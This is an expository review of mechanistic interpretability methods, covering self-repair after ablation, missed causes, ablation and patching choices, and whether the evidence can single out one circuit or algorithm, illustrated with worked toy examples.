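*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how later layers respond to interventions in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It measured the importance of each attention layer and each MLP layer in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

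A layer's direct effect is what its output directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Researchers can calculate this with everything else held fixed because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The layer's total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace its output, here with its output on another prompt, and let all later layers recompute.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

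Two different networks can both produce a figure of 70 percent. Suppose a component P adds 10 to the score in each. One network also has a backup component that adds 7, but only when P is missing. The other has a component that always subtracts 70 percent of whatever P adds.

| Network | Score with P | Score without P | Direct effect of P | Total effect of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 10 | 3 |
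| With a counterweight | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 | 3 |

In both networks, removing P lowers the score by 3 points instead of 10, so the measured self-repair is 7 points. But only the first network has another component that does P's job. In the second, the counterweight has nothing left to oppose once P is removed, and the score falls to zero. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would underestimate P's contribution in both networks. A researcher who assumed that all self-repair comes from backup components would wrongly conclude that the second network has one.

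McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of response. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations early in the network, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, produced the backup heads in the IOI circuit. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation, because the Chinchilla model they studied compensated despite having been trained without dropout.

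### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair has nothing to do with other components taking over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text and traced part of the compensation to layer normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains:

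change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in the head's direct effect

Here r is the size of the residual stream before the ablation divided by its size afterwards. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and r is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in size makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no component has started doing anything new.

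Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that the figure is only rough. Compensation varied so much between words that removing a helpful head sometimes improved the model's output. Some of the other compensation came from small groups of neurons that had been opposing the head, and these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has one clear mechanism.

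In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it mostly does, and that the mechanism is the counterweight. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the strength of the true-or-false signal in these neurons instead of deleting them. A dose of 1 left the signal as it was, 0 removed it, and −1 replaced it with the signal from the matching statement with the opposite answer.

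If a later component is a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat as the dose falls and then rise. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should change steadily:

contribution = own + γ × dose

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the researchers tested downstream, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. Components whose weights aligned more closely with the main neurons tended to have steeper slopes, which is further evidence that the opposition was there before anyone intervened.

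The researchers chose these 81 directions because their output weights favoured or opposed words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. The experiment also covered only one task and one word of output. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the pattern, all as counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more mixed result in Pythia-410M. As its researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one by one, other heads suppressed copied words less and less, and backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not respond this way when the researchers cut only the direct connections to them from the retrieval heads, so at least part of their response had a less direct cause.

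Opposition between components is common even without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, but an account of the models that do show it has to include components that partly cancel each other's contributions.

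Researchers can avoid the worst mistakes about self-repair by reporting direct and total effects separately, keeping the normalisation fixed, and changing activations gradually. The two effects can still differ, because the direct effect measures a component's own contribution in the undisturbed run, while the total effect measures what the network would lose without it.

### Causes that single removals miss

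Philosophers of causation have long known that removing a cause doesn't always remove its effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two of their standard problems to neural networks. In the first, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither caused the break.

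Mueller's network version has a neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron B that helps to predict country names. Suppose each detector is either 0 or 1 and B follows an S-shaped curve:

B = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6·geography − 6·politics))

With both detectors on, B is almost 1. Removing either one lowers B only to 0.95, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.1 would discard both, even though removing both lowers B to 0.05. The max(a, b) example had the same structure, but here each detector responds to something different. A researcher could separate them by testing texts that contain only geography terms or only political ones, which is why Mueller recommends varying the data as well as the interventions.

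The second problem is preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, but without it Billy's would have. Backup heads work like this. Say a head A1 adds 10 to the right answer's score and keeps a second head, A2, inactive. If A1 is removed, A2 adds 7, so the score falls by only 3.

| Heads removed | Contribution to the right answer | Change |
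|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| A1 | 7 | −3 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −10 |

Removing one head at a time reveals A1's effect only because A2 doesn't fully replace it. If A2 had added the full 10, neither head would have appeared to matter. A2 does nothing on this input unless A1 is removed, so a description of this one run can leave it out. But a description of all causal paths, or of other inputs on which A2 is active, has to include it. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads in the IOI circuit sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any intervention.

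Preemption has a fairly good remedy, because the known cause tells researchers where to start. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a method from a 2026 study of the same name, first removes the known heads, then ranks the others by how much more important they have become. In GPT-2 small, the researchers removed three heads that copy names and ranked the remaining 141. They measured how well the ranking identified eight known backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new method scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ranking by ordinary single ablations.

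Overdetermination offers no such starting point, since researchers can't detect either cause until they remove both. Only testing every combination of components is certain to find every case. Each component doubles the number of combinations, so n components need 2^n tests. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10^43 tests, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a billion tests a second.

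To rule out redundancy among heads, researchers have to test most combinations of them, unless they assume something about the network. If a behaviour fails only when five particular heads are all removed, tests that remove four or fewer of them won't reveal that it depends on them. Small redundancies can be found by exhaustive testing, since testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's heads takes only 10,296 runs per input, and testing all sets of three takes another 487,344. A step-by-step search like Wang and colleagues' can find larger sets, but it fails if adding a head to the set makes no visible difference until the set is complete.

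It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar functions usually add up, so removing one still makes some difference. Later research on missing OR routes gives more reason for concern, but most networks probably contain few cases as pure as the example of the two rocks.

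Researchers who keep only the components that change the final output can also miss the causes of intermediate steps. If one component affects a second, and the second affects the output, the first need not affect the output. Similarly, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. In an account of how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, a feature for "next item in a sequence" appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading to it. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output, and found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The new account explained how the model recognised a sequence, but it was longer and included features of doubtful relevance, such as one for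 numbered citations.

### What to put in a component's place

Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, its average output (mean ablation), its output on another input (resample ablation), or whichever value does the least damage to the network's performance (optimal ablation).

The four choices affect loss recovery, the share of the ablation's damage that an account avoids, as a small example shows. Suppose a component has the values 3, 3, 3, 4 and 12 on five inputs, and the network's loss rises by the distance between the true value and its replacement. Suppose also that replacing the true values with those predicted by a researcher's account raises the loss by 1 on average.

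| Ablation | Replacement | Average rise in loss | Score of the same account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Mean | 5 | 2.8 | 64% |
| Resample | Value from a random one of the five inputs | 3.04 | 67% |
| Optimal | 3 | 2.0 | 50% |

The account is equally accurate in every row, but it scores highest when the ablation does the most damage. Scores for real circuits also depend on how the ablation is done. The IOI circuit, for example, scored lower on faithfulness under a more precise procedure. A reader therefore can't tell which of two accounts is better by comparing a score of 80 percent from zero ablation with one of 64 percent from mean ablation.

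Each replacement also disturbs the network differently. Zero may be a value the component never takes. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the words on which the head had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75 percent and resample ablation on 90.66 percent. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been helping. Only normalisation could have responded to that head's removal, so the rescaling would have misled a researcher who concluded that the head had been harmful.

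An average can be just as unnatural. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the pair never reaches. Resample ablation uses a real activation, but one that carries information about the wrong input. Its effect also depends on which input the researcher draws, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each prompt. Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage, which makes it a good measure of how much the network depends on the component's variation. But the component may never take that value either.

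The idea of a dose explains why even a seemingly neutral replacement can go wrong. For a pair of matching true and false statements, the dose that a replacement gives on the true statement is

dose = (replacement − midpoint of the pair) / (half the difference between the pair)

where the difference is the true statement's activation minus the false one's. Suppose the main neuron has a value of 6 on one true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing the neuron's value with 0 gives a dose of −2, which doesn't remove the signal but reverses it at twice its normal strength. If the average over the whole dataset is 4.5, mean ablation leaves a quarter of the signal. In a second pair with values of 4.2 and 3.8, zero ablation gives a dose of −20, and mean ablation amplifies the signal to 2.5 times its normal strength.

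Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the dose in an ordinary ablation is determined by the data rather than the experimenter. Choosing the dose for each pair solves this problem when a clear opposite exists, as with true and false. The opposite or neutral value is much less obvious for a component that helps to write a poem.

### Activations the network never has

Activation patching can put a network into a state that no input produces, even though it uses activations from real inputs and so seems safer than ablation. A researcher usually copies only part of an activation, and the old and new parts may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. Taking the first coordinate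 from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although each coordinate occurs within it.

They then tested three common methods in language models, including SAE reconstruction and a method that searches for the directions corresponding to a variable. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from each other. The results may still be right if the difference doesn't affect later layers, or if those layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative.

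An intervention is misleading when it produces the expected output by a route the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of three units sum to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class contains two kinds of input. They added the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations of class B inputs, which is a common way to test whether a direction represents a class.

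| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A for both kinds of class B input, but through different units. For the second kind, it works through unit 1, which also produces answer A on some real class A inputs. For the first kind, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The output is the same in both cases, so the patch looks like a complete success unless one checks which units are active.

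In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related problem called the subspace illusion. Suppose a network reads a number x and stores it in h1 and h3, while h2 is always 0. Its output is 2·h2 + h3, so it ignores h1 and gets the answer from h3. A researcher who doesn't know this tests a direction made up equally of h1 and h2. While running the network on 1, the researcher replaces the activation along that direction with its value from a run on 5.

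On the original input, h1 + h2 is 1, and on the other input it is 5. Patching along the direction splits the difference of 4 equally between them, so h1 rises from 1 to 3 and h2 from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should if the direction stored x. But in the undisturbed network, h1 has no effect on the output and h2 never changes. The patch changes the output by using information in h1 to change h2, which the network never does on its own.

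Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. A network may use a direction that lies partly in a region later layers ignore, and splitting that direction into used and ignored parts would make a sound explanation look suspect. They also attributed the illusions Makelov's group found in real models to how the group trained and tested its directions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the remaining dispute as being about how common the problem is in practice. The arithmetic shows that it can happen, so a successful patch along a learned direction needs further checks.

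An unnatural activation can also leave the output unchanged in the tests researchers run but change it in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their small network by adding a value from the surrounding context. The network should choose a third class, C, only when this value exceeds 1. After a patch that seemed only to change B to A, the network chose C whenever the value exceeded 0.75. Tests with values below 0.75 would have missed this fault.

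One remedy is to keep patched activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained their alignment maps with a penalty on the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that should represent the same thing. On artificial data, this reduced the gap between patched and natural activations by more than three quarters, while the patches remained about 99.9 percent accurate. The maps also worked better on classes outside the training set.

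A smaller distance lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a short step can still switch on a unit that is normally inactive. Averages of natural activations aren't always safe either. In the three-unit network, the point halfway between the two kinds of class A activation has a total of 0, so the network would not assign it to class A.

To find out which checks work, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides a benchmark of real models with extra pathways that do nothing on the test prompts. Because the natural computation is unchanged, researchers can tell when an intervention succeeds by the wrong route and score methods on whether they detect it. A method that scores well could still miss a hidden pathway that arose during training and has a different form.

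### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a much simpler intervention on a system people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

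Removing a single transistor had no effect on any game for a little under half of the transistors, stopped all three games for a similar number, and stopped only one or two games for the rest. The chip has no part designed for Donkey Kong, but a researcher who knew only these results might conclude that it contained Donkey Kong transistors. Its transistors carry out basic operations such as adding two digits, and one can be essential to a single game because the other two never need that operation in the same way.

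The experimental results were all correct. Removing one of those transistors does stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. But it would be a mistake to treat the fact that a game needs a transistor as a description of what the transistor does. A more precise removal method would not have corrected this mistake, because the removals were already exact.

The comparison with neural networks has limits. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started, a far cruder measure than the change in a particular word's probability. They removed transistors one at a time, whereas researchers studying networks can test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. An engineer who swapped the digits entering an adder and saw the sum change correctly would learn much more than one who removed a transistor. A network's parts are also more likely than a chip's to compensate for a removed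 component, so a removal with no visible effect is weaker evidence that the component is unused.

The same mistake is still easy to make with networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish what an intervention shows from what researchers often conclude from it. If changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, this shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism or that the change will work against a new jailbreak. Likewise, ablating a circuit shows that the behaviour depends on it under that ablation, but not whether the behaviour also depends on other parts.

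### What better interventions can fix

Researchers can correct several of these problems with more careful experiments. They can choose the dose instead of using whatever dose the data happens to produce, hold normalisation fixed, ablate known components before looking for backups, and check whether a patch activates units that are silent on natural inputs. These steps take more computing time but need no new theory, and studies that omit them provide weaker evidence than they could.

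A harder problem is that small and large interventions fail in different ways, and no size of intervention avoids both failures. A very small change keeps the network close to its natural state, so we can learn a good deal about the undisturbed run from the response. But in the example with geography and political terms, B was already at the top of its curve. Lowering either detector from 1 to 0.99 would change B by less than 0.00001, so the detectors would seem irrelevant. Only removing both shows that B depends on them, but this puts the network in a state it may never reach on texts of that kind.

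Researchers can check an account against the undisturbed network by reading every activation in an ordinary run. If the account relies on a unit that was silent during that run, they can reject it. Reading activations alone can't show that a component matters, so the best evidence comes when the component is active as the account predicts and the output changes as predicted when researchers alter the component.

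Even perfect agreement between predicted and observed effects covers only the inputs, combinations of components and replacement values that researchers tried. An experiment can show that removing a certain set of components breaks a behaviour, but finding no effect in a million tests doesn't establish that no set would break it. To rule out an effect from the untested combinations, researchers have to know something about the network's structure that limits what those combinations could do.

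## Whether the evidence can single out one account

More than one account of a network may pass every test researchers run. An account is identifiable if the available evidence is compatible with it and no other. When several accounts fit the evidence, repeating the same measurements more precisely won't single one out, because the accounts all imply the same results.

### Counting the accounts that fit

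In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for rival accounts in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on toy tasks and tested two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and search the network's activations for a place where it could be running.

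Neither strategy led to a single answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit allowed several interpretations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as showing that researchers can match many algorithms to one network.

Some of these accounts differ only in how they label a neuron's values. Suppose a network decides whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and one of its neurons is high only when both are. If "high" means true, the neuron computes "both are 1", and the output can be "yes" only when that is false. If "low" means true, the same neuron computes "they are not both 1", and the output can be "yes" only when that is true. Both descriptions fit the same calculation. Four such neurons can be labeled in 16 ways,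 so a long list of interpretations may contain few real disagreements.

Rival circuits can differ in more than their labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example much like the earlier one with max(a, b). An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The three circuits in the table all match the network on ordinary runs, but they differ when a researcher switches on one node while X is 0.

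| Candidate | Ordinary runs | A set to 1 while X is 0 | B set to 1 while X is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Output equals X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Output equals X | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | Output equals X | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | Output equals X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes passes. A researcher who kept the smallest circuit that reproduced ordinary behaviour would have discarded that circuit and been unable to choose between two wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that its example is easy because the right interventions are known in advance.

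An account is never unique without a preference for small circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that does nothing, or rewriting the existing variables in new coordinates, gives a different causal graph with the same output. But the paper does not require circuits to be minimal, because earlier work showed that finding the smallest one is computationally intractable.

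### Experiments that narrow the field

The 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?" tried to break such ties in a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of two neurons each, so the researchers could list every circuit. Circuits 34 and 44 both gave the right answers, and testing them on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the usual range didn't clearly separate them. When the researchers changed neurons that each circuit shares with the full network, circuit 34 predicted the effects slightly better. Each circuit failed when the researchers pushed neurons outside it to extreme values.

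The fourth part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats each circuit as one block and the rest of the network as its environment. The researchers ran the network on two inputs and combined the block from one run with the environment from the other. They tested whether the block could restore its original answer in the other run's environment, and whether replacing the block destroyed the answer. Several circuits scored perfectly on both tests. The researchers then ran the same tests on the environment, which should not be able to restore the answer alone if the circuit contains the whole mechanism. Circuit 34 scored best on these tests.

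Choosing circuit 34 settled which neurons to include but not which connections between them, because several versions with the same neurons and different connections received identical scores. Even complete access to the network and an exhaustive search left more than one candidate, though we can't tell from one small network how often this happens.

Yavuz looked for rival accounts of real language models. The study follows a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect.

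Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models. One question requires a model to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. An answer "flipped" if the model came to prefer the intermediate step. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

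| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer. The neurons' effects mostly added up, which suggests that two subsets can each be enough to flip an answer without being rival mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and all 495 possible groups of four do so for the same reason: their combined effect is larger than the lead. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven chosen from the 12 must overlap.

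Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, many groups of neurons that look like rival accounts are parts of one account.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

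Causal abstraction should rule out some rival accounts, but its result depends on the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when researchers can use any map.

Suppose a network computes whether two bits, a and b, differ. One of its layers holds a single whole number from 1 to 4, a different one for each of the four possible inputs, and the later layers output "differ" when that number is 2 or 3. Three algorithms can compute this answer. The first copies a into a variable V and then compares V with b. The second copies b into V and then compares V with a. The third compares a with b directly, stores the result in V and outputs it. Each algorithm can have its own lookup table that translates the layer's number into V and any other value the algorithm needs.

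| Input (a, b) | Activation | Network's answer | V and b, if V copies a | V and a, if V copies b | V and a, if V stores the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | differ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | differ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | same | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

A researcher now runs the network on (1, 1) and replaces V with its value from the run on (0, 1). Under the algorithm that copies a, V becomes 0 while b stays 1. The table maps these values to activation 2, and the network outputs "differ", as the algorithm predicts. Under the algorithm that copies b, V is 1 in both runs, so nothing changes and the output stays "same". Under the last algorithm, V changes from 0 to 1, which gives activation 3 and the output "differ". All three algorithms pass this test and the same test for every other swap.

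Sutter and colleagues prove that such a match exists for any algorithm that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activation always reveals the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to host the algorithm's steps.
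- The network solves the task.

The proof follows the pattern of the example. Because the input can be recovered from the activation, a complex enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that activation. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map has then performed the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

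These assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct if their numbers have unlimited precision. Some designs can't produce every answer in theory, but in practice even models with large vocabularies seem able to. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn one from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

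The researchers therefore trained maps and tested them on examples not used in training. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to identify cases where the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which combine activations only by weighted sums, two of the three proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, which would suggest that the early layers hold the algorithms' variables. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complicated maps scored over 80 percent even on networks with random weights.

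One algorithm copied the first list into a variable and left the rest of the calculation to a single later step. No map scored much above 50 percent for this algorithm, probably because the non-linear map was still too simple. Researchers may therefore fail to find a rival account even when one exists in principle.

The other experiment used the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm identifies which of two names is repeated and outputs the other. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with all of them, and the alignment was perfect even when the models had random weights. A model that can't do the task can still align perfectly because the score covers only runs with a swap, in which the map rewrites the activation before the model finishes.

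### What a linear map assumes

Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but these may miss variables that a network represents in a curved or otherwise complicated way, such as the days of the week around a circle. Unrestricted maps can find these variables, but they can also find variables that the network doesn't use, and researchers haven't agreed on how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma.

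Allowing only linear maps therefore assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption needs its own evidence. If a linear map fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store its variables in another way. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons assumes even more. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons have clear functions, his evidence would help justify that requirement.

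Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In the earlier network that adds three numbers, neuron L3 holds twice the sum of the first two. Suppose L1 holds the third number and L2 holds twice the difference between the first and second. The output is L1 + L3/2. On the input [1, 3, 5], the three neurons hold 5, −4 and 8.

The original account says that the network first adds the first two numbers, and a swap of L3 supports it. But the sum of the last two numbers is also a weighted sum of neurons:

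second + third = L1 + (L3 − L2)/4

On [1, 3, 5] this gives 8, and on [4, 5, 6] it gives 11. A researcher can swap in the 11 by raising L1 from 5 to 8, which leaves the first number at 1. The network then outputs 8 + 4 = 12, as the rival account predicts. The earlier test, in which the two accounts predicted 14 and 12, refuted only the claim that L3 stores the rival's sum, not the rival algorithm itself. The directions for the rival's two variables are at right angles, so the stricter linear maps that many studies use would also allow the rival account.

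### Random networks as a control

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues reported that a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity in response to photographs of people. A scan involves thousands of separate tests, and some will look positive by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, there will be about 10 false alarms on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that study.

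The equivalent check for a neural network is to apply the same method to a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights. This null model shows how high the method scores when there is nothing to find. If an explanation scores 85 on a trained network, but the same method scores between 80 and 86 on 20 random ones, the 85 is almost no evidence of what training produced.

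Some popular methods do poorly on this check. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature could be high even for these networks. A random network still turns similar texts into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to Korean text although the network has learned nothing about Korean. The description may correctly identify which texts activate the feature without explaining how the network computes its answers.

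This shows that the score can't separate what the network learned from what was already in the text. Features from trained networks may still be meaningful, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as their effect on the output.

The Pythia experiments include the untrained model as a control, and the results favour simple maps. For the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began, so its success on the trained model is not evidence of learning. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training progressed. A linear map came close only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. This is a reason to take the linear result more seriously than the eight-layer one.

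A null model has to match the claim under test. In another experiment, Yavuz picked 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a circuit for capitals.

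When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they could not have carried information specific to Paris. The random neurons were a good control for whether the group mattered, but only the swap between questions could test whether the group encoded the answer.

### The observer's choice of variables

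Some researchers go further and argue from these results that a network has no single set of causal variables to discover, because the person studying it chooses the variables.

Suppose a network has two activations, h1 and h2, and its output equals h1. One researcher describes the network with h1 and h2. Raising h2 by 1 while holding h1 fixed doesn't change the output, so h2 isn't a cause of the output in this description. Another researcher describes the same network with h2 and the sum s = h1 + h2, so the output equals s − h2. Raising h2 by 1 while holding s fixed lowers the output by 1, so h2 is a cause in this description.

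Both are right about the same network. Whether h2 matters depends on what else is held fixed, which in turn depends on the other variables in the description. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* raises this as a problem for standard causal models, where researchers must choose the variables first, even though nobody knows in advance which units of a language model are meaningful.

The circuit researchers find can also depend on how they intervene. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added random noise to the input of GPT-2 small and then looked for the components that carried the effect. Stronger or weaker noise led to different circuits. According to the paper, this is because researchers are asking a different question when they change the noise. A component that carries the effect of a small disturbance may not carry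 the effect of a large one.

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Likewise, what researchers can discover about a network depends on which interventions they can perform on it.

An observer's choice of variables determines which questions the evidence answers, but the results aren't arbitrary, because they depend on the network. Similarly, the filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. Once the researchers above have stated their variables, each can be wrong about what happens when h2 changes.

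### When rival accounts do no harm

If two accounts give the same predictions, a person who needs only predictions can use either. For example, each account of the three-number network is exactly right about every input and every change to its own variables, provided its user keeps the accompanying map. The two accounts are more like two sets of coordinates than two conflicting theories.

In the two-node example, by contrast, the "A only" and "B only" circuits agree on every ordinary input, but deleting A does not stop the behaviour. Rival accounts are harmless only for the uses on which they agree. An auditor may care about a rare input or a later change to the model, and agreement on ordinary text is little evidence about either.

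When accounts make the same predictions, researchers can still prefer one for its explanatory virtues, the qualities besides fit to the evidence that make an explanation good. Simplicity is the most common of these. A fair comparison has to count both the algorithm and the map that fits it to the network, because a short algorithm with an enormous lookup table isn't a short explanation. The Pythia results support this way of counting, because the map needed to fit the same algorithm became simpler as the model learned the task.

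If one map has 1,000 adjustable numbers and passes 90 percent of swaps, and another has 100,000 and passes 99 percent, there is no obvious way to decide which is better. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers faced the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy with probes and never resolved it. Those researchers tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and measuring the combined length of a description of the probe and its errors.

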